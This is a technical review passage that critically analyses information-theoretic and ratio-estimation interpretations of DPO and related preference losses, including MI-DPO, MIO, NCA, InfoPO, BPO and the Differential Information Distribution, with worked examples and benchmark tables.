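For example, suppose the matching answer earns a reward of 1 and the other answer earns 0. At β = 1, the best policy gives the matching answer 73% of the time and conveys 0.11 nats of information about the prompt. By rate–distortion theory, this is also the least information needed to convey a fair coin flip with a 27% error rate.

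Unlike DPO's penalty, this one makes the best policy for each prompt depend on the other prompts. If A is the correct answer to 90% of prompts and B to the other 10%, the best policy at β = 1 always answers A. It starts to distinguish the prompts only when β falls below 0.46. A KL penalty with a uniform reference policy treats each prompt separately, so at β = 1 the best policy would answer the rare prompts correctly 73% of the time.

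A mutual information penalty would also be a poor way to keep a language model near its starting point. Most long responses make sense for only one prompt. If no response fits two prompts, m(y) is p(x)π(y|x), and the mutual information equals the entropy of the prompts, whatever the responses are. With a million equally common prompts, that is 13.8 nats. The penalty is lower for generic responses that suit many prompts, but it does not affect the choice among responses specific to one prompt.

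### Choosing priors to recover other losses

To obtain a loss, Tutunov and colleagues hold ζ fixed and repeat DPO's derivation. The optimal policy is proportional to ζ(y) exp(r(x, y)/β), and the resulting loss, mutual information DPO (MI-DPO), is

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/ζ(y_w)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/ζ(y_l))).

They then look for priors that turn this formula into existing losses, and find one for each of eight methods. The table shows five of them. Its notation omits the prompt, and n is the number of tokens in y.

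| Method | Prior | Contains the trained policy? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | π_ref(y) | No |
| DICE, an iterative version of DPO | the policy from the previous round | No |
| R-DPO, which discourages long responses | π_ref(y) e^(−cn), for a constant c | No |
| Token-level DPO | π_ref(y) e^(−K(y)) | Yes |
| SimPO | π_θ(y)^(1 − 1/n), times e^(γ/2β) for winners and e^(−γ/2β) for losers | Yes |

Token-level DPO adds β K(y) to the usual implicit reward of each response y. K(y) is the KL divergence from the reference model's next-token probabilities to the trained model's, summed over positions in the response.

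None of the eight priors gives a mutual information penalty, because all of them depend on the prompt. If ζ could vary with the prompt, the policy itself would minimise the penalty, reducing it to zero. DPO's prior does vary with the prompt, but it is fixed rather than chosen to minimise the penalty. If the reference policy is the 90% accurate one above, DPO's penalty for keeping that policy is zero, although the mutual information is 0.37.

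The uniform prior behind SimPO's entropy derivation satisfies the requirement. With N possible responses, the average divergence from this prior is log N minus the average entropy, which is an upper bound on the mutual information. But the uniform prior reproduces neither length normalisation nor the target margin, so Tutunov and colleagues use the more complicated prior in the table.

The prior proposed for SimPO invalidates another step of the derivation. The formula for the optimal policy holds only if ζ stays fixed while π varies, but SimPO's prior changes with every training step. Differentiating the objective with π inside the prior produces extra terms, including the length-dependent one that had to be cancelled in the previous section. Token-level DPO has the same problem, as do three of the methods not shown in the table.

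SimPO's prior also depends on which response won. With β = 2 and γ = 1, it favours each winner over its loser by an extra factor of 1.65. Tutunov and colleagues therefore assume that no response wins one comparison and loses another for the same prompt, as when answers are either right or wrong. This assumption conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model, which their derivation also uses. Under that model every response sometimes loses, so the assumption fails once there are enough labels.

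If the prior may contain the trained policy, the method can reproduce any loss of the form −log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l)), whatever the score s. One only has to set

ζ(y) ∝ π_θ(y|x) exp(−s(y)/β).

The score could be the number of vowels in the response, which would make the loss independent of the policy. The result for SimPO therefore shows only that its loss can be rewritten in this form. The result for R-DPO is more meaningful because its prior is fixed and shows that the method solves the RLHF problem with a reference policy that favours shorter text.

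### Learning the prior

Tutunov and colleagues also propose minimising the MI-DPO loss over the policy and the prior together. They prove that the minimum loss is then at least as low as with any fixed prior, and conclude that this is a more promising approach to alignment. The inequality holds because minimising over an extra variable can't raise the minimum, but a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better policy.

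The loss depends only on the ratio of π_θ to ζ, so training can lower it by changing the prior without changing the policy. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With β = 1 and a prior of (0.78, 0.17, 0.04), the reference policy achieves the lowest possible loss, even though it gives the worst response the highest probability. Every other policy with positive probabilities is also optimal under some prior. In the tabular case, a fixed positive prior already allows the lowest possible loss, so learning the prior cannot reduce the loss further.

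Minimising the preference loss also selects whichever prior best fits the labels, rather than the marginal m, which the reward objective selects and which gives mutual information. Using m in the loss would not help with long responses. If each response fits only one prompt, the score β log(π_θ/m) is β log(1/p(x)) for both winner and loser, so the loss stays at log 2 ≈ 0.69 for every policy. The paper contains no experiments.

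### Bounds on information

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, interpret RLHF and DPO as ways to maximise mutual information. The same work also appears under the title *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*. Their starting point is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. For two variables A and B and any function T, called a critic,

I(A; B) ≥ E_joint[T(a, b)] − log E_product[exp(T(a, b))].

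The first average is over pairs that occur together, and the second is over pairs whose members are drawn independently from A and B. The bound is exact when T is the logarithm of a pair's joint probability divided by its probability under independent draws. In the example with two prompts, this critic is log 1.8 for a matching answer and log 0.2 for the other, and the bound equals the true value of 0.37. The MINE method trains a neural network as the critic.

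Contrastive learning, which teaches a model to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, uses a related bound. With one real pair and one mismatched pair, known as a negative, it is

I(A; B) ≥ log 2 − E[−log σ(T(real) − T(mismatched))].

The expression inside the average has the form of the DPO loss, which is never below zero, so the bound cannot exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), however much information the variables share. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9 share 0.83 nats, so a bound that uses a single negative must underestimate their mutual information. With K pairs in total, including the positive one, the ceiling is log K. Lv and colleagues also give log K but count only the negatives, which would make the ceiling zero for DPO because it uses one losing response.

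### From the bound to the DPO loss

Lv and colleagues assume that winners come from one model, π_chosen, and losers from another, π_rejection. Training should increase the mutual information between π_θ and π_chosen and reduce that between π_θ and π_rejection. They apply the Donsker–Varadhan bound to π_θ and π_chosen, then add responses from π_rejection to the term inside the logarithm, which can only lower the bound. Estimating the result from one winner and one loser gives

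log σ(T(y_w) − T(y_l)).

If T is a reward model, maximising this expression is the first stage of RLHF. If T is β log(π_θ/π_ref), it is DPO.

Lv and colleagues derive the correct loss, but they do not clearly define the mutual information in the derivation. Mutual information requires a joint distribution, and they do not specify one for the responses from π_θ and π_chosen. If the two models respond independently to the same prompt, the mutual information between their responses, given the prompt, is zero for every policy.

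The mutual information between responses from π_chosen and π_θ can be positive when it is not conditioned on the prompt, but it does not measure response quality. Suppose two equally common prompts have different correct answers. π_chosen always answers correctly, while π_θ always gives the same wrong answer to the first prompt and a different wrong answer to the second. The prompt can be determined from either policy's response, so the mutual information reaches its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats even though π_θ is never right.

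The estimate also uses the same winner to represent pairs drawn jointly and pairs drawn independently, so it never compares the two kinds of pair. Because the estimate is always negative and mutual information never is, the estimate is not a useful lower bound.

DPO's critic also contains the wrong model for this argument. The derivation defines T as log(π_θ/π_chosen) for winners, but DPO uses π_ref. To connect them, Lv and colleagues assume that π_chosen is proportional to π_ref exp(αr) and take r to be the implicit reward of π_θ. Substituting gives, apart from a constant,

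log(π_θ/π_chosen) = (1 − αβ) log(π_θ/π_ref).

When α = 1/β, π_chosen is the RLHF optimum for this reward, which is π_θ itself, so the critic is zero for every response. When α is larger, the critic has the wrong sign. Also, the critics for the winning and losing responses have the same factor only if π_chosen and π_rejection have the same α, which makes them the same model. Since the bound allows any critic, it would be simpler to use β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the start.

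Lv and colleagues derive the second stage of RLHF from the same bound by moving a logarithm inside an average. This step introduces an error that grows with the variance of π_θ/π_ref, and they suggest this explains why PPO clips its updates. But PPO's clipping limits the ratio of the current policy to the policy that generated the latest responses, not to the reference policy.

### Can RLHF exceed the base model?

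The first version of the paper concluded that RLHF only amplifies abilities the base model already has. Lv and colleagues defined a model as able to answer a question if it assigns the correct answer a non-zero probability. Since π_chosen is a reweighted version of π_ref, an answer with zero probability under the base model also has zero probability under π_chosen.

The conclusion is true but trivial under this definition. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so every base model, including a network with random weights, is "able" to answer every question.

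A later version adds a theorem about very unlikely answers in response to this objection. According to the theorem, the Donsker–Varadhan estimate's influence on an answer y* is at most 2L π_θ(y*|x), where L is a constant, so training barely affects an answer that the policy almost never gives. However, the proof still relies on the disputed assumption that π_ref gives y* zero probability. That assumption also implies that y* never appears in the preference data. If y* does appear as a winner, DPO's initial gradient weight is β/2, however unlikely y* is.

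Reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses does have a limit of this kind, but it does not depend on mutual information. A response's expected contribution to the policy gradient is proportional to its probability, because the policy must generate a response before it can receive a reward. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a million and training samples eight responses per prompt, the policy would need an average of about 125,000 visits to that prompt to produce the answer once.

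The RLHF objective itself has no such barrier. At β = 0.1, if that answer's reward is 2 higher than every other response's, the optimal policy gives it 99.8% of the time. The difficulty is finding the answer, and Lv and colleagues note that developers often fine-tune on good examples first to make correct answers more likely. They also cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, who found that reasoning after reinforcement learning almost always stayed within what the base model could already produce. This finding is evidence about particular training runs, and the theorem does not prove that the limit holds in general.

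### MIO and noise contrastive alignment

Lv and colleagues replace the Donsker–Varadhan bound with an estimator based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. They tested both on pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with one negative. The Jensen–Shannon estimates were not consistently more accurate, but their gradients varied much less. Applied to preference pairs, the new estimator gives mutual information optimisation (MIO). With u = β log(π_θ/π_ref) for each response, its loss is

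−log σ(u_w) − ½ log σ(−u_w) − ½ log σ(−u_l).

The derivative of the MIO loss with respect to u_w is 1.5σ(u_w) − 1, which is zero when u_w = log 2. MIO therefore has a target for the winner, and training raises the winner's probability if u_w is below log 2. DPO constrains only the gap between the two responses, so both can become less likely.

MIO's loss is identical to the preference-pair loss of an earlier method, NCA, as implemented in the widely used TRL training library. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) introduced NCA, which is based on noise contrastive estimation, a technique that trains a classifier to separate real data from noise. Here the winners are the data, and the noise is an equal mixture of winners and losers.

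This origin makes the optimum easier to find. Let P be the distribution of winners and Q that of losers. The loss is lowest when e^u = P/(½P + ½Q), a ratio that never exceeds 2. If the reference policy generated both responses in every pair, the mixture ½P + ½Q is π_ref, and at β = 1 the optimal policy is P. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners has the same optimum. For the responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy is (0.35, 0.34, 0.30), which is much closer to the reference policy than DPO's optimum of (0.18, 0.29, 0.53).

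NCA's companion method, InfoNCA, uses several responses with numerical rewards. It applies a softmax to the rewards to get target probabilities, then trains the softmax of the implicit rewards to match those targets. InfoNCA becomes DPO when there are two responses and the better one has all the target probability. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* reports that training on reward scores works better than training on preferences alone, because the scores also provide information about mediocre responses. When trained on pairs, NCA outperformed DPO at complex reasoning. The paper attributes this to NCA keeping the probabilities of preferred responses from falling.

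Lv and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on eight benchmarks. MIO scored highest on five benchmarks with Mistral, seven with Llama 3 and all eight with Qwen2.5. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on AQuA-RAT, a test of algebraic word problems.

| Method | GSM8K, Mistral 7B | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | AQuA-RAT, Mistral 7B | AQuA-RAT, Llama 3 8B | AQuA-RAT, Qwen2.5 7B |
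|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 19.3% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| DPO | 36.5% | 54.4% | 73.5% | 19.7% | 23.6% | 22.8% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 53.4% | 71.7% | 18.1% | 24.8% | 26.0% |
| KTO | 41.8% | 55.6% | 75.1% | 21.7% | 22.1% | 20.1% |
| NCA | 37.7% | 54.8% | 72.6% | 18.5% | 25.2% | 22.1% |
| MIO | 40.2% | 56.9% | 75.4% | 24.8% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

The gap between NCA and MIO cannot come from the loss formula, so it must come from the settings or from chance. Lv and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.15 for NCA and from 5 to 10 for MIO. They also describe averaging log-probabilities over tokens, which the derivation does not include. If those choices can add 8 points to a score on AQuA-RAT, the smaller gaps between MIO and the other methods are weak evidence for MIO's theory. The results on MATH, one of the eight benchmarks, are also uninformative.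 Every method scored below 0.3% on it, even though most of the Qwen models scored 45% or more on a subset of its hardest problems, which suggests a fault in the grading.

A smaller experiment used four prompts, ten responses and a three-layer network. When the loser started with a very low probability, DPO reduced the probabilities of both winner and loser, but MIO did not. Lv and colleagues explain this by differentiating the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability. As the loser's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit, while the winner's derivative shrinks to zero. But training changes the probabilities through the network's weights, so likelihood displacement still depends on how the gradients of the two log-probabilities overlap. The proof that MIO keeps suppressing losers has a similar weakness, since the derivative it relies on grows without limit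 only when β is below 1.

### InfoPO

*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses variables with a clearer meaning. It considers the mutual information, given the prompt, between a response Y and a label C that records whether the response was preferred. The contrastive bound gives the DPO loss when there is one negative and the critic is β log(π_θ/π_ref). The bound's ceiling of log 2 matters less here, because a yes-or-no label carries at most log 2 of information.

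This version still does not match the bound, which requires negatives that combine a response with an independently drawn label, but DPO's losing responses keep their true labels. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the losing responses are samples from π_ref, but a losing response is typically worse than a random sample because it has lost a comparison.

Better training tightens the bound on this information but does not increase the information itself, which is a fixed property of the preference data. If winners and losers are equally common and have the distributions P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and Q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the information is 0.125 nats for any policy.

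InfoPO uses a different bound, known as NWJ after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan:

I ≥ E_joint[T] − E_product[exp(T)] + 1.

Setting T to log(π_θ/π_ref) and dropping constants gives the loss

−log π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x).

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the winner. If the losers came from π_ref, the second term would average Σ π_θ(y|x) = 1, so InfoPO would be ordinary fine-tuning apart from sampling noise. The loser term therefore has an effect only because the assumption is false. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, if both responses are sampled from π_ref and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, InfoPO's optimum is (0.24, 0.32, 0.44), between those of fine-tuning and DPO.

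Xiao and colleagues also state that minimising their loss minimises KL(π_θ‖π_chosen), which favours a policy that concentrates on a few good responses. Under their sampling assumption, however, the loss equals the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π_chosen‖π_θ), plus a constant.

The loss explains why winners keep their probability. At the start of training, the winner and the loser both have a gradient weight of 1. Once the loser's log-probability has fallen by 5 nats, its weight is 0.007 while the winner's is still 1, so training is almost pure fine-tuning on the winner. The table compares InfoPO with other methods on UltraFeedback, including contrastive preference optimisation, which also has a fine-tuning term.

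| Method | GSM8K, Mistral 7B | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.8% | 38.7% | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| SimPO | 22.2% | 31.5% | 20.8% | 20.3% |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | 33.1% | 46.9% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| InfoPO | 32.1% | 49.1% | 21.6% | 26.6% |

The two methods with a fine-tuning term score similarly in mathematics, which suggests that this term preserves mathematical ability. InfoPO's advantage over contrastive preference optimisation is in chat. The mathematics scores depend heavily on the training and test procedure. DPO scored about 15 points lower here on GSM8K than in the MIO experiments, although both groups trained Mistral and Llama 3 models on the same dataset.

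### When training does increase the information

Some methods apply DPO to an information quantity that the policy can change. *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* builds preference pairs without a judge. The winner is the model's response to the correct prompt, and the loser is its response to a random, unrelated prompt. Losers therefore follow the marginal distribution m, and these pairs fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the reward

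log(π_ref(y|x)/m(y)).

This is the pointwise mutual information between prompt and response, and its average is I(X; Y). DPO then favours responses that are much more likely for the given prompt than for others. In the example with two prompts, one round at β = 1 raises the frequency of the matching answer from 90% to 99% and the mutual information from 0.37 to 0.63. Tutunov and colleagues propose the reverse objective, which would penalise this increase.

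The method improved personalisation by 3–16% over prompting in most experiments with Llama and Qwen models, and also helped with mathematics and multiple-choice questions. However, the reward does not measure correctness, so if the base model usually gives a wrong answer that is specific to the prompt, training will make that answer more common.

*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to train a model that users can steer. The prompt includes a preference vector W, which sets the relative importance of goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The objective adds I(Y; W|X), the mutual information between the response and the vector, to a weighted sum of DPO objectives, one for each goal. The joint distribution is explicit here because the policy conditions each response on W.

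To estimate this information, Xie and colleagues compare a response's implicit reward under the vector that produced it with its implicit reward under a randomly drawn one. Gradients flow only through the reward under the random vector, so this term makes the response less likely under that vector without directly reinforcing it under the original. The information term cannot replace the preference labels, because a model that became more cautious when asked to be helpful, and more helpful when asked to be cautious, would convey just as much information about the vector.

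## DPO as ratio estimation and as a Bayesian update

It is hard to say which mutual information DPO increases, if any. Two other interpretations use a simpler quantity, a ratio of probabilities, and start from the preference data without assuming a reward. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, give one motive for starting there. They argue that the RLHF objective lacks a theoretical justification and favours deterministic policies. (With β fixed above zero, the RLHF optimum still gives every response some probability.)

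### From preference odds to policy ratios

If y_1 beats y_2 with probability p, its odds of winning are p/(1 − p). Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, show that DPO's optimal policy satisfies

π*(y_1)/π*(y_2) = (π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 1, C beats A with odds of 7.39 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the reference ratio of C to A, 0.4, gives the optimal ratio, 2.96. The same calculation gives 1.63 for B to A. The only probabilities that have these ratios and add up to one are the RLHF optimum, (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The calculation uses neither a reward nor a partition function.

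The equation rearranges DPO's preference model, so the optimum is not new. But it turns training into estimating a ratio from samples, a problem statisticians have studied for decades. Let Δ be the implicit reward gap between the winner and the loser, and let R = e^(−Δ). Then R is the model's estimate of the odds that the loser would win, and the true odds are R_data = (1 − p)/p. For C against A, R starts at 1 and should end at 0.14. Higuchi and Suzuki also estimate a ratio, but from unpaired data, and their target is the distribution of good responses.

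Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori showed in 2012 that many methods of ratio estimation minimise a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. For a convex function h, the divergence here is the average over recorded pairs of

h(R_data) − h(R) − h′(R)(R_data − R).

Nobody knows R_data, but one can remove it. Multiplying the frequency with which y_1 beats y_2 by R_data gives the frequency with which y_2 beats y_1. The average of h′(R) R_data is therefore the average of h′ over the same pairs with winner and loser swapped, and swapping them turns R into 1/R. Apart from a constant, the divergence is the average of

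R h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R).

Kim and colleagues call this loss Bregman preference optimisation (BPO). When h(R) = ½[R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)], BPO reduces to log(1 + R), which is the DPO loss.

### Different losses with the same optimum

Kim and colleagues prove that every strictly convex, twice differentiable h leads to the same population optimum. Whatever h is, if y_1 leads y_2 by Δ, the gradient from a label favouring y_2 is e^Δ times as large as the gradient from a label favouring y_1, and has the opposite sign. The two therefore cancel on average when the odds of y_1 winning are e^Δ. The choice of h only scales both gradients by the same factor, which changes how much influence each pair has.

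Their own family of losses, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), has a parameter λ:

¼[R^(λ+1)/(λ + 1) − R^(−λ)/λ], with ¼(R + log R) when λ = 0.

The table shows the push from one label, depending on the winner's current lead.

| Loss | Winner trails by 2 | Level | Winner leads by 2 | Winner leads by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
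| SBA, λ = 0 | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| SBA, λ = 1 | 13.7 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 13.6 |

At λ = −0.5, SBA is the exponential loss e^(−Δ/2). The loss e^(−Δ) would halve the reward gap, and the factor of ½ prevents this.

When λ is positive, the push to widen the winner's lead eventually grows as the lead does. Repeated noisy labels would stop this growth, because the occasional label favouring the other response pushes back even harder. But most datasets label each pair only once, and the loss on such a pair has no lower limit when λ is zero or more. The theorem excludes this case by requiring every response to have some chance of beating every other. Kim and colleagues saw very large gradients when R became small, so in the dialogue experiments they stopped R from falling below 0.01. Training on a pair then ends once the winner leads by 4.6, which caps the lead much as IPO's target does. The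 limit on R also moves the optimum away from DPO's for any preference stronger than 99%.

The theorem also requires a positive reference policy, data on every pair, a policy class that contains the optimum, and Bradley–Terry preferences. The last condition is a real restriction, although Kim and colleagues present the Bradley–Terry model as a consequence of fitting the reward by logistic regression. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time. No policy can match all three odds, so the optimum is a compromise that depends on h. With a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and equally common pairs, A's implicit reward exceeds C's by 1.37 under DPO and by 1.19 under SBA with λ = 1.

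The reinforcement learning derivation determines which policy is optimal, but it uses the logarithmic loss only because that loss gives maximum likelihood. Ratio matching shows that one can change the loss and keep the target. It takes the reference ratio and the exponent 1/β from DPO, so it does not explain why the target should have this form. f-DPO, by contrast, changes the target by changing the penalty.

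An earlier method, f-PO, is also designed to reach DPO's optimum using other divergences, but it needs a reward model and an estimate of the partition function. Kim and colleagues point out that its version for preference pairs, which needs less computation, isn't guaranteed to reach that optimum. With Jeffrey divergence, for example, this version predicts a win probability of only 69% for a response that wins 80% of the time.

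### Experiments with ratio matching

Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Win rate | Entropy of responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 3.35 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5% | 2.37 |
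| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 54.5% | 2.53 |
| BPO, SBA with λ = 1.2 | 57.0% | 3.01 |

Only BPO improved on DPO in both columns. But the test used 100 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and 57.0% was the best result among eight values of λ; the worst was 46.0%. At λ = 1, SBA scored 56.5%, while the same loss multiplied by eight scored 50.5%. This gap also suggests noise, because the optimiser, RMSprop, should cancel most of the effect of a constant factor, as Adam does. However, scale did matter at larger λ, where the unscaled losses failed to train.

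On Reddit summaries written by GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, BPO won 61.0% of comparisons with the preferred summaries, against 47.0% for DPO and 52.5% for f-PO.

BPO's best-known result is a length-corrected win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 53.7% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 38.0% and 36.5%, a difference well within BPO's margin of error. The theorem does not cover these runs, which replaced the logarithmic loss in SimPO rather than DPO. Because of SimPO's target margin γ, swapping winner and loser turns R into e^(2γ)/R instead of 1/R, so the unknown ratio no longer cancels correctly. With DPO's own ratio, BPO raised the win rate of a Mistral 7B model from 15.1% to 19.1%. The 15.1% baseline came from published results, so differences in training settings may have contributed to the gain.

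Later work extends the method. *BSO* (2026) applies ratio matching to safety training, and *TokenRatio* (2026) applies it to individual tokens.

### The Differential Information Distribution

In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask what evidence would update π_ref to π*. They compare the two policies on the same response, whereas ratio matching compares two responses under one policy.

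Let X be a property that a response may have, such as being safe. Assume that the probability of X depends only on the response and not on the model that wrote it. By Bayes' rule, a model that starts from π_ref and learns that its response has property X should give y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) P(X|y). For the result to be π*, P(X|y) must be proportional to π*(y)/π_ref(y). The Differential Information Distribution (DID) is this ratio, scaled to add up to one:

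q(y) = (π*(y)/π_ref(y)) / Σ (π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)), where the sum runs over all responses y′.

In the example, the ratios are 0.36, 0.97 and 2.65, so q = (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), which is the softmax of the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy cancels, so in general q is proportional to exp(r/β). Therefore q is the normalised likelihood from Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account of RLHF. It is also the optimum of the maximum entropy problem behind SimPO.

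Won and colleagues prove that a suitable X exists for any two policies that give every response a positive probability. If the set of responses is finite, setting P(X|y) to a small enough multiple of the ratio is sufficient. The proof also covers training that makes a model worse, so calling a change of policy a Bayesian update does not imply that the evidence was good.

### When preferences encode this information

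The main theorems concern data without a judge. The winner comes from π_ref and the loser from another policy, π_l, and the label records which policy wrote which response. (Won and colleagues justify the choice of π_ref by the common practice of fine-tuning the reference model on the winners.) For two responses in such a pair, Bayes' rule gives the probability that y_1 is the winner:

σ(log(π_ref(y_1)/π_l(y_1)) − log(π_ref(y_2)/π_l(y_2))).

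This is the Bradley–Terry model with log(π_ref/π_l) as the reward. In Theorem 3.3, Won and colleagues add a power-law condition, that π_ref/π_l is proportional to (π*/π_ref)^β. The win probabilities then depend on β log(π*/π_ref), as in DPO. Won and colleagues describe these preferences as encoding the differential information.

Solving the condition for π_l gives the ideal distribution of losing responses, which is proportional to π_ref (π_ref/π*)^β. In the example, this distribution is (0.78, 0.17, 0.04), the same as RLHF would produce at β = 1 with the sign of every reward reversed. Researchers disagree about whether losers should be much worse than winners or only slightly worse, and the formula supports neither view. Won and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot sample from this distribution without already knowing π*.

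The condition is less demanding than it looks. For any positive π_ref and π_l on a finite set of responses, exactly one policy satisfies it, the one proportional to

π_ref (π_ref/π_l)^(1/β).

The theorem therefore identifies the policy that DPO will approach, but does not show that this policy is good. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so even a small difference in style between the two sources has a large effect on the target.

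Unlike the reinforcement learning derivation, this result does not assume a judge with a hidden reward. It also applies when the winners come from a third model π_s, as in Olmo 3's preference data. The target is then proportional to π_ref (π_s/π_l)^(1/β). The formula assumes that the two responses are independent, which is false when a judge picks the winner from two responses by the same model. In the running example with a Bradley–Terry judge, estimating the odds that C beats A from their frequencies among winners and losers would give 5.8 to 1, but the true odds are 7.4 to 1.

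Theorem 3.4 states that, when preferences encode the differential information, maximum likelihood recovers π* only if the reward is β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. With unlimited data, fitting makes exp(r) proportional to (π*/π_ref)^β, so this is the only formula for r that works for every possible target.

The theorem is correct in this sense, but the log-ratio comes from the condition it assumes. If preferences encoded the target policy directly, with win probabilities that depend on β log π*, the same argument would single out β log π as the only valid reward. Whether the theorem applies in practice therefore depends on what real preferences encode.

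Won and colleagues argue that the power law is a natural assumption. Methods such as SimPO try to widen the log-probability gap between winner and loser, and in Theorem 3.5 they claim that an ordering of policies by this gap is equivalent to the power law when the gaps differ greatly. Their proof relies on inferring matching rewards from win probabilities that are all close to 1. This inference fails because reward gaps of 10 and 20 both give win probabilities above 99.99%, so the ordering does not imply the power law, although the converse holds.

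### Tests on synthetic and real data

In a synthetic test with 32 possible responses, Won and colleagues chose π_l to satisfy the power law exactly. DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than SimPO, ORPO and two other methods. The result confirms the algebra but cannot show whether real data satisfy the power law.

For real data, Won and colleagues used UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, a dataset generated by language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each, comparing DPO's reward, β log(π/π_ref), with β log π at four values of β. A separate 27-billion-parameter reward model gave higher scores to responses from the models trained with DPO's reward. Won and colleagues conclude that the preferences are better described as encoding differential information than the target policy.

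The experiment does not test the power law, and it compares only two hypotheses, both of which could be false. A simpler explanation of the result is that DPO stays closer to a good starting model, which could help it win whatever the preferences encode. The reward β log π has no reference policy and no length normalisation, and SimPO without length normalisation also did worse than DPO in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

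### The entropy of the distribution

Won and colleagues next use the entropy of q to explain what a model learns. They claim that q has lower entropy than π_ref if training reinforces the reference policy, concentrating probability on responses that were already likely, and higher entropy if training spreads probability more widely. They attribute likelihood displacement to preferences with a high-entropy q, which they expect when judges weigh many qualities at once.

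For text of unlimited length, this entropy may not exist. If the two policies are equal, every ratio is 1 and the sum in the definition is infinite. The sum also diverges whenever the reward is bounded below, as does the partition function in SimPO's maximum entropy derivation. Won and colleagues use a uniform prior over responses, which requires a finite set of responses. The entropy depends on the sum, but the theorems about preferences do not, because the sum cancels when two responses are compared.

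A length limit makes the sum finite but doesn't solve the problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, nearly all possible responses are nonsense. If training left their ratios near 1, they would have almost all of the probability under q, and the entropy of q would be about 44,000 nats. Won and colleagues assume that q gives such responses almost no probability.

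The claim can fail even with three responses. Moving the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.55, 0.28, 0.17) makes the reference policy's most likely response even more likely, but q becomes (0.38, 0.32, 0.29), with an entropy of 1.09 nats, compared with 1.03 for the reference policy. Any small change in the policy leaves q nearly uniform. Displacement can also occur when q has low entropy. In the running example, q has an entropy of 0.83 nats, and B becomes less likely even though it beats A. Won and colleagues describe their argument for the claim as qualitative.

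They estimated the entropy of q in two ways. First, they trained a model on the preference data with the reward β log π and measured its entropy. Second, they trained a model to prefer a DPO policy's responses to the reference policy's, with log π as the reward. According to their theory, both models should converge to the same q. The table shows the results for Mistral on Magpie-Pro, where the reference policy's entropy was 418 nats.

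| β | Entropy of q from preference data, nats | Entropy of q from the DPO policy, nats | DPO's Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 882 | 426 | 18.5% |
| 0.1 | 694 | 236 | 23.4% |
| 0.05 | 731 | 376 | 22.4% |
| 0.02 | 710 | 334 | 20.1% |

The estimates from preference data are all above 418, as the explanation of displacement requires. But three of the four estimates from the DPO policies are below 418, even though preferred responses became less likely in every DPO run. Won and colleagues treat the value of 236 as an outlier because the model behind it fitted badly. The model's probabilities rose with the ratio π/π_ref on only 28% of prompts, fewer than expected by chance.

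To see what the entropy affects, Won and colleagues designed DPO-PG, which raises the winner's log-probability and removes any part of the update that would also raise the loser's. DPO-PG usually did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard. With Gemma 2 9B trained on Magpie-Pro, for example, it scored 24.9%, against 33.8% to 36.7% for DPO. DPO-PG did better than DPO across eight question-answering benchmarks, and its estimated entropy was usually lower. They conclude that following open-ended instructions requires high-entropy information and that factual questions benefit from low-entropy information. A revised version, *Differential Information Distribution*, adds experiments on Qwen3 4B and keeps this conclusion.

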